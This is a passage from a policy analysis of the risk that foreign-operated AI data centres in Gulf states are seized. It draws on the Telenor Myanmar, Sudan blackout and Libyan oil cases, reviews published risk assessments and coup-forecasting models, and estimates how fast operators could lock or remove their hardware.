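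The contact point found that, after the coup, Telenor met every request from the regime for old call and location records. Telenor received 153 such requests in 2021, including some from before the coup, and a single request could cover several people.

Telenor says it considered deleting the records, but they were on tapes as well as disks, in an area under martial law. The company thought the regime would probably notice before the work was finished and might execute the employees responsible. This is believable, though Telenor has an obvious interest in the argument. Telenor is easier to criticize for its planning before the 2021 coup. The contact point found that it had no exit plan and had not considered a return to full military rule. It might have been able to reduce the records it stored in Myanmar while deleting them was still safe.

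An AI operator's logs of what people ask a model can be as revealing as phone records. If the logs are stored in the host state, armed groups can force local staff to hand them over. If the logs are stored abroad and local staff can't access them, threatening the staff won't directly produce them, but a captor may not believe this and could still use the staff as hostages.

### A buyer the army would accept

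Telenor considered giving up its license, abandoning the network or selling it. It concluded that the army would not let it give up the license, and that either doing so or abandoning the network would leave its foreign staff trapped. In July 2021 it agreed to sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. M1 would pay $55 million of that over five years.

Telenor had already written off the unit in May, at a loss of about $752 million, according to Business Recorder's *Telenor sells Myanmar operations to M1 Group for $105m*. Telenor (2021) valued the whole enterprise at about $600 million, but such a figure normally includes debts as well as the price of the shares. M1 may have ended up paying nothing, since Telenor later said that the unit's bank accounts in Myanmar held more cash at the time of the sale than Telenor received for it.

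The regime then required M1 to bring in a local majority owner. According to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the partner was Shwe Byain Phyu, whose chairman was a director of a company in the consortium that part-owned Mytel, the army's mobile operator. This undid Telenor's argument that a sale would preserve an operator independent of the regime. The sale closed on March 25, 2022, almost 14 months after the coup, and the new owners got the customer records and intercept equipment along with the network.

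Although Telenor signed a contract and received some money, this was a seizure because it lost control without freely consenting. The army needed only the power to approve the buyer and to keep Telenor's managers in the country until they sold, so it never had to nationalize anything. Ooredoo later sold its Myanmar business too.

### The claims that followed Telenor home

The Norwegian contact point concluded in December 2025 that Telenor should not have systematically prioritized its own employees over other people at risk. The contact point can't order compensation, and Telenor (2025) disputed several of its conclusions the same day.

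A lawsuit could cost Telenor more. On April 8, 2026, a Swedish nonprofit filed a class action over the data of at least 1,253 phone numbers, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice and Accountability Initiative v. Telenor ASA*. The claimants link the handovers to the execution of one prominent dissident and the imprisonment of another. They want about €9,000 per customer, or at least 130 million kroner in total, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. A Norwegian district court let the case go ahead in September, and Telenor appealed in October, according to Hasselgård and Nordahl's *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (2026).

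Norwegian police raided Telenor's headquarters on September 15, 2026. They suspect the company of aiding crimes against humanity by handing over the data, and of breaching sanctions by selling the intercept equipment without a permit, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Telenor says its employees risked prison, torture or death if they disobeyed, and that no individual is under investigation.

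Nobody has yet ruled on whether this defense works. An American operator would face different laws but should expect people to ask, years later, why its staff could hand over the data at all.

### The blackout in Sudan

War broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). By early 2024 the RSF held most of Khartoum, the capital, including the main data centers of the three big mobile operators: state-owned Sudani, Kuwaiti-owned Zain, and MTN, part of a South African group.

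In early February 2024 their networks went down across most of the country. Traffic data show Sudani and MTN failing completely on the afternoon of February 2, according to Global Voices. An account carried by allAfrica says RSF fighters raided the three companies' main switches on February 4 and forced engineers at gunpoint to cut the service. Industry sources told Reuters that the shutdown began on February 5 and took two days, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout*. The traffic data are the best evidence of when the shutdown started, and the later dates may refer to further stages.

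The RSF denied responsibility and blamed the army. Zain's chief executive blamed the RSF, according to Sudan Tribune's *RSF shut down Sudan’s telecoms network* (2024). He is probably right, since the RSF controlled the buildings. Sudan's telecom regulator alleged that the RSF wanted the companies to restore service in Darfur, the western region where it was strongest, but the RSF denied this too.

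The RSF fighters reportedly knew more about networks than the soldiers in Myanmar did. They brought technicians to check that the engineers obeyed. The EastAfrican's *RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan, sources say* cites two industry sources who said the RSF avoided permanent damage. By controlling a few rooms in Khartoum, the RSF also forced Zain to stop phone service hundreds of kilometers away in Port Sudan and River Nile state, which the army held.

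This power didn't last, because the operators still had towers, staff and customers in army-held areas. They needed a new core, the central equipment that recognizes customers and routes their traffic, and they set it up in Port Sudan, on the Red Sea. Sudani began restoring service there and in neighboring states on February 12, ten days after its network failed, according to the traffic data. Zain took longer, and Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan* mentions unverified reports that Zain's service might return once it had a new data center in Port Sudan. MTN's return is harder to date. In March, Amnesty International's *Sudan* (2024) described people who still could not reach relatives, including some in Khartoum.

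The blackout therefore also hurt people in the area the RSF controlled. Many Sudanese relied on banking apps, and people in parts of Khartoum state paid as much as 30 percent to turn a transfer into cash.

The operators had depended on Khartoum through more than nine months of fighting there. Sudani's quick recovery suggests it could have moved its core earlier, though the companies may have feared that doing so would provoke the RSF. An AI operator could not replace tens of thousands of chips in ten days, so a captor would have leverage over it for much longer.

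Yemen's telecoms are split in a similar way. When the Houthis captured the capital, Sanaa, in 2014, they gained the headquarters of YemenNet, the main internet provider, and they kept earning money from customers in areas their enemies governed. The internationally recognized government launched a rival provider, AdenNet, in 2018, but much of the government's territory still relied on networks run from Sanaa.

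### Libya's one legal oil seller

After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, armed groups took over many of Libya's oil fields and ports. The government split in two in 2014, and the eastern side set up its own version of the National Oil Corporation (NOC), the state company in Tripoli that sold Libya's oil. The UN Security Council kept recognizing the Tripoli company as the only legitimate seller.

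This policy had begun in March 2014, when a militia loaded oil onto the tanker *Morning Glory* at a port it controlled. US Navy commandos boarded the ship off Cyprus and sent the cargo back. The Security Council then passed Resolution 2146, which let it blacklist ships that carried oil out of Libya illegally. A blacklisted ship can't easily enter a port, and the oil's real owner may sue a refinery that buys its cargo.

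The eastern company tried to export its first cargo of oil in April 2016. The NOC in Tripoli ordered employees at the port of Hariga not to load it, according to Libyan Express' *National Oil Company moves to foil attempt to illegally sell crude oil*. The tanker *Distya Ameya* still left for Malta with 650,000 barrels, Energia.gr reported, which was about two days of Libya's exports at the time and worth some $30 million. The Security Council blacklisted the ship, Malta turned it away, and it unloaded at a port in western Libya. The export failed because the NOC's right to sell the oil was recognized abroad, even though its orders to staff had not stopped the loading.

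A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2017 that Libya's oil ports had changed hands repeatedly, but that the warring parties had largely avoided damaging them and had always left the terminals to managers from the National Oil Corporation (NOC). The oil money went to the central bank, which paid public wages on both sides of the country, so every faction had some reason to keep the oil flowing.

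In June 2018 Khalifa Haftar, the commander who controlled the east, broke with this practice. His forces had just recaptured the main oil ports from a rival, and he handed them to the eastern oil company. No buyers came forward and Libya's exports fell by half, according to the International Crisis Group. Haftar gave the ports back to the NOC in July.

Guards at Libya's oil ports could still make money by blocking exports. One force kept several large terminals closed for most of the period from 2013 to 2016, and the Tripoli government finally agreed to pay the guards' wages as part of a deal to reopen them. The guards probably earned far less this way than they would have by selling the oil.

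The single-seller rule has also weakened. Arkenu, a private company set up in 2023 and linked to the eastern rulers, has exported oil worth at least $600 million, according to Baird Maritime's *Libya's rival eastern administration nurtures rogue oil exporter*. The Security Council still recognizes only the NOC, but this limits what fighters can earn only while foreign governments enforce it.

### The gate, the staff, the power and the right to sell

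| Kind of control | What its holder can do | What its holder can't do alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate | Stop work, shut others out or wreck the site | Run anything complicated | RSF fighters in Khartoum |
| The staff | Keep the equipment running, or refuse to | Protect themselves | Telenor's engineers in Myanmar |
| The power supply | Stop the equipment from outside | Start it again without the people inside | No clear case in these three countries |
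| The recognized right to sell | Collect payment and scare off a rival's buyers | Produce anything to sell | The NOC in Tripoli |

The first three mostly let their holder stop a business. Profiting from the business usually requires all four, or a deal with whoever holds the rest. Myanmar's army came closest to holding all four because it could force its way into the site, threaten the staff and, as the government, grant or withdraw the license.

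These cases provide little evidence about the power supply. Soldiers in Mandalay switched off the equipment from inside the building. A phone company's data center can run on diesel generators for days, which a gigawatt AI campus can't, so the power plants would matter much more there.

The right to sell would probably matter less at an AI campus than it did in Libya. Oil has to leave by ship, which satellites can see, but a captor could deliver computing over a cable or use it itself, for example to run open models for its own army. However, stolen oil is easier to use, because any refinery can process it, while locked machines are useless until someone gets them working.

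### An AI campus split among several sides

If a Gulf state broke apart, which none is close to doing, one faction could hold the data-center campus, another the power plant, and a third the coastal station where the data cables land. The administrators would be in the United States.

If the third faction cut off the administrators before they could lock the machines, the local engineers would become the most valuable people on the site. The first faction would then have good reason to bring its own technicians to watch them, as the RSF did.

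The second faction could shut down the campus at any time by cutting its power, which might help the operator. If the operator has set up the machines to fetch their encryption keys from abroad whenever they start, an outage would lock them even with the cables down. The first faction would therefore want to avoid even a short outage and might pay heavily for electricity.

Leaving the operator in charge and sharing the income, as Libya's factions did, seems unlikely to work for a campus. Libya's factions tolerated the NOC because oil paid for almost everything and could be produced only in Libya. A campus would earn much less than a Gulf state's oil, and its American customers would move their work to other countries at the first sign of fighting. The campus would most likely sit idle under guard.

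The danger would grow if one side started to win. A faction that wanted computing for its own use could do without foreign customers, and perhaps without the cables. It would still need steady power and capable engineers, such as those at G42.

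## Published assessments of the risk to Gulf AI campuses

Since at least 2024, analysts have warned that the United States could lose control of AI clusters (large groups of linked chips) in the Gulf. The warnings mostly concern a ruler turning against the United States or an enemy attack. Of ten assessments from 2025 and 2026, none discusses a coup, a disputed succession or a regime change in a Gulf state, and none estimates the probability that an operator will lose a campus.

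### A host that takes the machines

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and widely read case against building in the Gulf. He argued that the largest clusters would become national security assets and belonged in the United States, even though Middle Eastern autocracies were offering cheap power. He warned that in the Gulf, spies might steal the model weights and the clusters would be at the mercy of dictators.

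Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reviewed Aschenbrenner's essay in May 2026 and found that Washington had made commercial deals and loosened export controls, contrary to the security response the essay predicted. The essay's forecast of American policy was wrong, but that provides little evidence about the danger itself, because Stargate UAE had not yet started up.

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* (2025) says Gulf states might "even try to seize control of the chips" if they concluded that the United States was not keeping its side of the bargain, or if AI became so important that they felt they had to control more of it. The article mentions freezing payments and returning to Chinese suppliers first, so it seems to present seizure as the extreme case. It also says American officials may fear that a single national project could gather all the chips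 on the site, especially if G42 owned the cluster and American companies only rented it. This could apply to Stargate UAE if G42 owns its chips.

In July 2025 Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked what would happen if the UAE had enough computing to overtake the United States and no longer needed American partners. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) recommends training the most advanced models only in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying other partners with smaller amounts of computing. She suggests a remote site in Australia modeled on Pine Gap, a secret joint facility that the two countries set up by treaty in 1966. Permission for the CIA's posts in Iran, by contrast, depended on the shah.

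Egan sees little immediate risk that the Gulf states will switch completely to Chinese technology, because China can't make enough advanced chips even for itself. She wants Washington to keep checking whether a rival supply of chips is emerging. Such a supply is the most useful warning sign in the ten assessments, since large chip exports would be hard to hide.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), by Rocha, Belle and colleagues, points out that host governments may also have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. Once a company has built a site, the host can use it as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, because moving would be so expensive.

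The Brookings paper came out on August 3 and mainly sets out questions for a nine-month series. Later papers are supposed to assess how likely and severe each threat is, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google is one of the American companies that can receive chips in the UAE without a licence.

### A host that drifts away from Washington

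Joseph Farsakh of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* (CSIS, 2026) that advisers in Gulf royal courts now ask whether siding with the United States protected their countries or made them targets. Farsakh thinks Gulf governments will most likely seek more independence from the United States without breaking with it, and keep investing in technology much as before.

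Farsakh offers Qatar and Kuwait as models because they kept more distance from American and Israeli policy. But the article also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long war could shrink each of their economies by up to 14 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the UAE and 3 percent for Saudi Arabia. That distance did not spare them economic damage, so other Gulf rulers may see less reason to copy them.

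*The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, also from 2026, looks at how much independence the Gulf states could achieve. They need American permission for chips, and a data center on their soil may still fall under its foreign operator's jurisdiction. But they are hedging. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has put money into Mistral, a French AI developer. An Abu Dhabi university worked with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras on K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open model from China's Alibaba.

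K2 Think is relevant to a seizure because it suggests that Abu Dhabi already has people who can adapt and deploy an open model. If OpenAI locked its own models, those people could run an open one instead, provided they could get into the machines.

### War

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, which Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin wrote just before the war, warned that Iran and its allies could attack data centers, their power supplies and undersea cables, as they had attacked oil facilities. Iran soon hit data centers, but the article had given no odds or date, so an operator could not have used it to decide when to act.

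Jesse Marks's *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, written in the first week of the war, recommends contracts that let critical AI systems move to secure sites in allied countries within minutes, mainly to keep public services running. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, for example, which uses Microsoft's cloud and G42's technology, offers 950 government services and has cut offline dealings with the government by 90 percent.

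The same contract could help in a seizure, because the host and the operator would already have agreed on who may move what. But a host might refuse to sign a contract that let the operator empty the campus when the host most needed it.

RUSI asks whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-operated data centers, and what the companies would owe in return. Many existing partnerships don't cover these questions. The Lowy Institute in Australia observes that their designers were mainly worried about software failures, insiders and cyberattacks, which may explain the omission.

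Other analysts think the war has changed less than it seems. Alexander (2026) took this position in April in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*. Soliman made a similar case in May and again in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, published on July 16, eight days after the ceasefire collapsed. Both of Soliman's articles are about whether the Gulf remains a good place to build. In May Soliman predicted that the growing clusters would attract everyone with a stake in who controls them, but then discussed air defense.

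In *The Compute Coalition*, Carnegie Endowment researchers Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the returns on a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries and estimated the war's effects on them. Without those effects, the UAE came first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, mainly because projects there start up sooner.

| Scenario for the UAE | Delay | Extra construction cost, excluding computing equipment | War insurance per year, as a share of capital cost | Return compared with the United States |
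|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

None of these scenarios includes a chance of losing the data center altogether. By a rough calculation, a 3.4 percent chance of seizure on opening day would cancel the UAE's peacetime lead (1 − 1/1.035) if the seizure wiped out the project's whole value. The break-even chance would be higher for a seizure late in the project's twelve-year life, when the operator had already earned most of its money. It would be lower if the operator had also paid for the chips and could not recover the cost.

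### What insurers charge

Insurance prices are the closest thing to a published probability. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that buys a year's cover, insurers presumably expected average payouts of less than 5 percent of the insured value, since they also have costs and want a profit. The chance of a total loss would be lower still, because some payouts would be for partial damage.

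This price is a poor forecast, though. It was only about $260,000 before the war, so insurers did not anticipate the attacks and raised it in response. It is also five times the rate in Carnegie's long-war scenario. Carnegie may have understated the UAE's insurance costs, unless prices have since fallen or owners insure only part of what they build.

Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* reports that the insurance broker Marsh now considers separate political violence cover essential in markets near a conflict, because standard policies usually exclude war. This cover pays for physical damage, lost business and recovery costs. It might not pay if a government took over a campus without damaging it, so an operator would need to check whether the campus was also insured against expropriation.

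### Which triggers the analysts consider

| Assessment | Date | Trigger | Likelihood or time frame | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security | 2025 | The host feels cheated, or AI becomes vital to it | Over several years | Much larger Chinese chip exports |
| Egan | July 2025 | The UAE no longer needs American partners | Little immediate risk | A rival supply of advanced chips |
| Yacoubian and Zabin | Just before the war | Iran or its allies attack | None given | None given |
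| Marks | First week of the war | War | None given | None given |
| RUSI | 2026 | Attacks on commercial clouds | Other attackers will probably follow Iran | None given |
| Farsakh | 2026 | Gulf states seek more independence | Gradual change likelier than a break | Gulf money slows or goes elsewhere |
| *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* | 2026 | Dependence on American permission, and war | None given | None given |
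| Soliman | May 2026 | War | None given | A lasting agreement between Washington and Tehran |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | June 2026 | War, and a host that threatens to cut off computing | Delays of 6 or 12 months | None given |
| Brookings | August 2026 | Theft, legal orders, host leverage and attack | Promised for later papers | None given |

The omission of succession is most striking in Egan's report, which identifies Sheikh Tahnoon as the leader of the UAE's AI program and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as the leader of Saudi Arabia's. Egan also writes that the Saudi ruler can change a law within weeks if it gets in his way. He presents this mainly as a reason the kingdom can build quickly, but a successor would have the same power to change the terms on which an American company operates.

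The lack of attention to succession disputes is partly understandable, because the Gulf dynasties have been so durable and from March 2026 there was a war to write about. But an operator that relied on these ten assessments would have almost no guidance on what to do if two princes both claimed to be in charge, despite having many ideas for protecting a campus from drones.

### What a host would lose

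A host that seized a campus would soon have outdated models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a copy in a local data center falls behind once its maker withdraws. The US government has also shown it is willing to cut off access. On June 12, 2026, it barred non-Americans from two of the most advanced models, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds*.

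The host would lose income too. By Carnegie's figures, a 100-megawatt data center with current Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center would earn almost $2 billion a month. The host would receive only part of this, but most of it would disappear if the American customers left.

In return, the host would get the hardware. Computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data center's capital cost. For the $30 billion Stargate UAE, that is about $24 billion, roughly what a campus of this size would earn in a year. Soliman notes that the Gulf states provide the capital in many of these deals, so a host could be seizing equipment it had largely paid for.

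A Gulf state that seized a data center would also put its money in the United States at risk. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed about $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States, according to Farsakh. They have probably spent only part of this, but Washington could freeze whatever is already in the country, as it considered doing with Libya's reserves in 1969. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are competing for the same companies, so a company that lost a data center in one could take its next project to the other.

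These are good reasons for a secure ruler not to seize a campus, but they don't rule out threats. The host would lose little by threatening to cut a campus's power unless it had to carry out the threat. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a host's potential leverage to that of OPEC members over energy. They think a host could do real harm with even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing if it could credibly take that share offline. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will probably use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The full 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would be just under 5 percent of that.

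### When the losses might not matter

A ruler who expects to be overthrown next month has little reason to care about next year's chip deliveries. This follows from the reasoning in the ten assessments, which assumes that the host wants the partnership to last, but none of them develops the point.

However, a government fighting for survival needs protection more than computing, and in the Gulf that protection comes largely from the United States. All six ruling families have been under attack or threat for much of 2026, and none is known to have seized an American data center. Desperation would make seizure more attractive mainly if the United States had already abandoned the ruler or was helping his enemies.

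The other possibility is that AI becomes so powerful that no government is willing to let foreigners control it, a fear raised both by Aschenbrenner and in Just Security. The June cutoff makes this easier to imagine. It showed Gulf rulers what they could lose by angering Washington, but also that they could lose access without doing anything wrong.

Secrecy could be another motive for seizure. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* explains that a ministry's questions to an AI model reveal which emergencies it is preparing for. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities use legal process to get such records from American companies, even when the servers are abroad. In a quarrel with Washington, a host government might want those records under its own control. But it would be simpler to stop asking American models sensitive questions, which a government with its own models could do.

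Even if AI became decisive, a host that gained access to the machines would need a model good enough to justify the break with Washington. An open model might be good enough for surveillance or air defense but leave the host well behind the leading American companies. If the weights of the best models were on the site and the host could decrypt them, it would have much more to gain, at least until newer models surpassed them.

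Even if AI had not changed, a new ruler whom Washington opposed might have little left to lose, because the United States could already have stopped chip shipments, frozen the money and withdrawn its protection.

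## How much warning coups, collapses and invasions give

Statistical models can identify countries where a coup is more likely, but most of their alarms are false and they predict timing poorly. Governments can collapse within days once their soldiers stop fighting, as happened in Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024. An operator in the Gulf should therefore expect any warning to be either unreliable or very short. It could lock its machines within minutes, but shipping them home would take weeks or months.

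### What counts as a coup

Most coup forecasts rely on a list kept by the political scientists Powell and Thyne. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in that period, of which 227 succeeded. They still update the list, and most recently added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026.

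By this definition, a prince who deposes his father has carried out a coup. But a plot that the authorities break up beforehand doesn't count, so the list would leave out the 1996 plot against Qatar's emir. Powell and Thyne exclude plots because they are hard to verify and because governments sometimes invent them to justify arrests. The *Coup d'État Project*, a list from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, includes conspiracies, which make up 281 of its 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026.

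The choice of coup list affects how we judge a forecast. If a model predicted a coup and the ruler then arrested the plotters, the danger was real, but the forecast would look like a false alarm when checked against the Powell and Thyne list.

### An 80 percent accurate model with 93 percent false alarms

The best-known forecasting model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reported that the model could identify countries heading for instability two years in advance, with over 80 percent accuracy. The paper counts civil wars, mass killings by governments, and sudden shifts toward dictatorship or state collapse as instability. The model has only four inputs: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four bordering countries have major internal conflicts,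 and whether the state discriminates severely against a minority.

The researchers tested the model by matching each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable that year. The model classified 80 percent of the outbreaks and 82 percent of the stable cases correctly.

They then tested it on nearly every country from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to make each forecast. Each case was one country in one year. The riskiest fifth of cases included 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but 233 of the 251 cases in that fifth, about 93 percent, were false alarms in which the country stayed stable.

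The model was no worse than before at telling the two groups apart. With the same error rates, about 60 percent of its alarms would be right in the matched sample but only 7 percent in the field, because outbreaks made up a quarter of the matched sample and one in 59 of the real cases. The matched sample was also easier because its stable cases had to be free of instability for years before and afterward, which left out many borderline countries.

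*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later found that the model had performed best in the 1995–2004 test period and relatively poorly since. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. The paper concludes that the causes of instability change over time, so a model's good record in one decade is weak evidence of how well it will predict the next.

The model is even less useful for the Gulf. Goldstone and colleagues class Saudi Arabia as a full autocracy, one of the most stable types in their data. The UAE has only two land neighbors, so the model's input for conflicts in bordering countries could never raise its estimated risk. Goldstone and colleagues also omit the 1969 coup against King Idris of Libya from their list of 141 instability episodes, presumably because one autocracy replaced another.

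### Forecasts for shorter periods

Infant mortality changes too slowly to show which month is dangerous. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) therefore added monthly counts of protests and government infighting, drawn from news reports, to forecast coups, revolts and assassinations that remove a leader. Given one month with such a removal and one without, their model rated the month with the removal as riskier 84 percent of the time.

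A user still has to choose the level of risk that sets off an alarm. At a low setting, the model flagged 22 of the 44 months with a change between 2001 and 2014, but it also raised 2,199 false alarms. A higher setting reduced the false alarms to 77 but flagged only four of those months.

The same team's forecast for the first half of 2015 ranked Burkina Faso highest, with a risk of about 6 percent. Yemen was not in the top seven, although the Houthis had already captured the capital and forced the president to resign that January. The team reviewed the miss in Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015).

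CoupCast, which Curtis Bell started at the nonprofit One Earth Future, published monthly estimates of coup risk for each country. Its data covered leaders, elections, conflicts and rainfall. The original files stop in August 2021. The project then moved to a university, with a relaunch planned for spring 2025.

In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) gave yearly risks for 161 countries, the highest being 12 percent for Burundi. In a later test by Predictive Heuristics, which covered 2010 to 2019 and included only 18 cases of a coup attempt, the model's average precision (roughly, the share of alarms that were right, averaged across alarm thresholds) was about 5 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for random guessing.

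More recent models look better partly because the events they forecast are more common. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports a ranking score of 95 percent and warnings 6 to 12 months ahead, but its instability events occur in 11 percent of cases, about nine times as often as the coup attempts in the 2010–2019 test. The International Monetary Fund's *Political Fragility* (2024) reports that its model gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020 to 2023. That is encouraging, but we would also need to know how many countries that had no coup got a high probability.

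### What an alarm is worth

Suppose there are 160 countries and four coup attempts a year, each in a different country. A model flags 20 countries, and 60 percent of the attempts occur in those 20.

| | Attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2.4 | 17.6 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 1.6 | 138.4 | 140 |
| Total | 4 | 156 | 160 |

The model is correct for 2.4 of the 20 countries it flags, so 88 percent of its alarms are false. Its overall accuracy is also 88 percent, because it classifies 140.8 of the 160 countries correctly. A model that never predicted a coup would be 97.5 percent accurate but would give no warning.

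The flags are still informative, since a flagged country has a 12 percent chance of a coup attempt, about ten times the chance in an unflagged one. But only about half of attempts succeed, and a successful coup may not lead to a seizure, so a flag alone would rarely justify moving a data center. It could justify asking more questions or delaying the next delivery of chips.

### Why palace coups are harder to forecast

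A palace coup needs only a few relatives and some guards. It may happen without protests or mutinies, and the people who know about it have good reason to keep it secret. Ward and Beger acknowledge that their models can't measure what happens inside the Kremlin or the White House. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017* (2017) adds that infighting within the military is hard to measure, and that countries without regular elections, such as Saudi Arabia, pose problems for models that use election dates.

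The standard predictors of coups may even be misleading in Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a paper by students at the London School of Economics, finds that the military's influence over government is by far the strongest predictor. In both places the ruling family controls the army, which would normally suggest a low risk, but this offers little protection against a prince who commands some of the troops.

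There are also very few Gulf palace coups to learn from, and a rate of around 1 percent a year makes it hard to design a useful alarm. Even if a family quarrel made a coup five times as likely, there would still be about a 95 percent chance of no coup that year. An operator could at least track changes from a country's own normal level, as LSE recommends, instead of comparing Abu Dhabi with Burundi.

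### Kabul in 2021 and Damascus in 2024

In June 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, US intelligence agencies reportedly concluded that the Afghan government could fall within six months of the withdrawal. Their earlier estimate had been up to two years. On July 8 President Biden was still contrasting the government's 300,000 troops with about 75,000 Taliban fighters. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on August 6. By August 11 American officials were telling reporters that Kabul might be cut off in 30 days and fall in 90. The Taliban entered the city on August 15, four days later.

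The Syrian government fell almost as fast. The front lines of its civil war had barely moved since 2020, and the Arab League had readmitted President Bashar al-Assad's government in 2023. On November 27, 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked toward Aleppo. They took most of the city within three days and Hama on December 5. On December 8, 11 days after the offensive began, they entered Damascus and Assad fled to Russia. Few foreign governments had expected his government to fall, much as the CIA had expected the shah to survive in 1978.

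Iran, one of Assad's main allies, reportedly began evacuating officers and embassy staff on December 6, two days before a crowd looted its embassy. Iran had time to move people but not to protect what they left behind.

In both countries, soldiers stopped fighting once they expected others to stop, because a soldier who holds his position while the units around him go home may die for nothing. The Taliban made leaving easier by offering safe passage, and sometimes money, to those who surrendered. Assad tried to keep career soldiers fighting by raising their pay by half on December 4, but a raise is worth little when the government may fall before paying it.

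The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of chain reaction in 1978. Suppose an army has ten garrisons. The first surrenders as soon as anyone attacks, the second surrenders once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on, until all ten have fallen. If the second garrison instead waits for two surrenders, only the first falls, though an analyst who counted troops and weapons would see no difference between the two armies.

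Coups depend on expectations too. Ward and Beger note that plotters used to seize radio and television stations to make it seem that they had already won.

An estimate of the time left before a government falls will therefore be too long if it is based on how fast the army is losing ground and the losses are about to speed up. Early surrenders are a better warning than the distance between the fighting and the capital. So is the loss of a foreign protector, because it changes every soldier's expectations at the same time. The Afghan army lost American air support and maintenance crews. Assad had less help from Russia, which was fighting in Ukraine, and from the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, which had been weakened by a war with Israel.

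### What an operator can do in minutes, days and months

The times below are rough estimates for Stargate UAE, with the assumptions behind them.

| Action | Time needed | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Minutes | The network works, and someone on duty has authority to give the order |
| Erase model weights | Seconds to 2 hours | Deleting an encryption key takes seconds. Overwriting a full 30-terabyte drive at 5 gigabytes per second takes 100 minutes, and all drives run at once |
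| Get foreign staff out | 1 to 3 days | 300 employees and 600 relatives need four flights with 225 seats each, or 18 buses to Oman |
| Remove the cabinets from the first two buildings | 25 days | 20 trained crews each drain, disconnect and pack 2 of the 1,000 cabinets a day |
| Remove the cabinets from the full gigawatt | 125 days | The same crews remove about 5,000 cabinets |

Deleting an encryption key protects weights stored on a drive but not a copy already loaded into the chips' memory, so the operator would also have to stop the jobs and cut power to the machines. It should decide in advance who can order this outside working hours. It could also issue credentials that expire every few hours unless someone abroad renews them. The machines would then lock if a captor cut the cables, but they would also lock after an ordinary cable fault.

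If soldiers are already at the gate, the operator can't get its staff out before it locks the machines. It can reduce the danger to staff beforehand by keeping few foreign staff at the site and telling the host that nobody in the country can undo a lockout.

Removing the cabinets depends most on other people. Emptying the first two buildings would take about 20 flights by large cargo aircraft, at 50 cabinets per flight. The operator would also need permission to export the chips, a legal right to take them, and another liquid-cooled data center to put them in. Removing only the trays that hold the chips would be faster, but the operator would then need new cabinets for them. The Air Force took about six months to clear Wheelus, even with Libya's cooperation.

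Nine days passed between the fall of the first Afghan provincial capital and the fall of Kabul. At the pace in the table, crews could have removed 360 cabinets in that time, but only if they had been ready and started on the first day, when officials still thought they had months.

### The cost of acting on a false alarm

An operator should act when the chance of a seizure, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. LSE similarly points out that the right alarm threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

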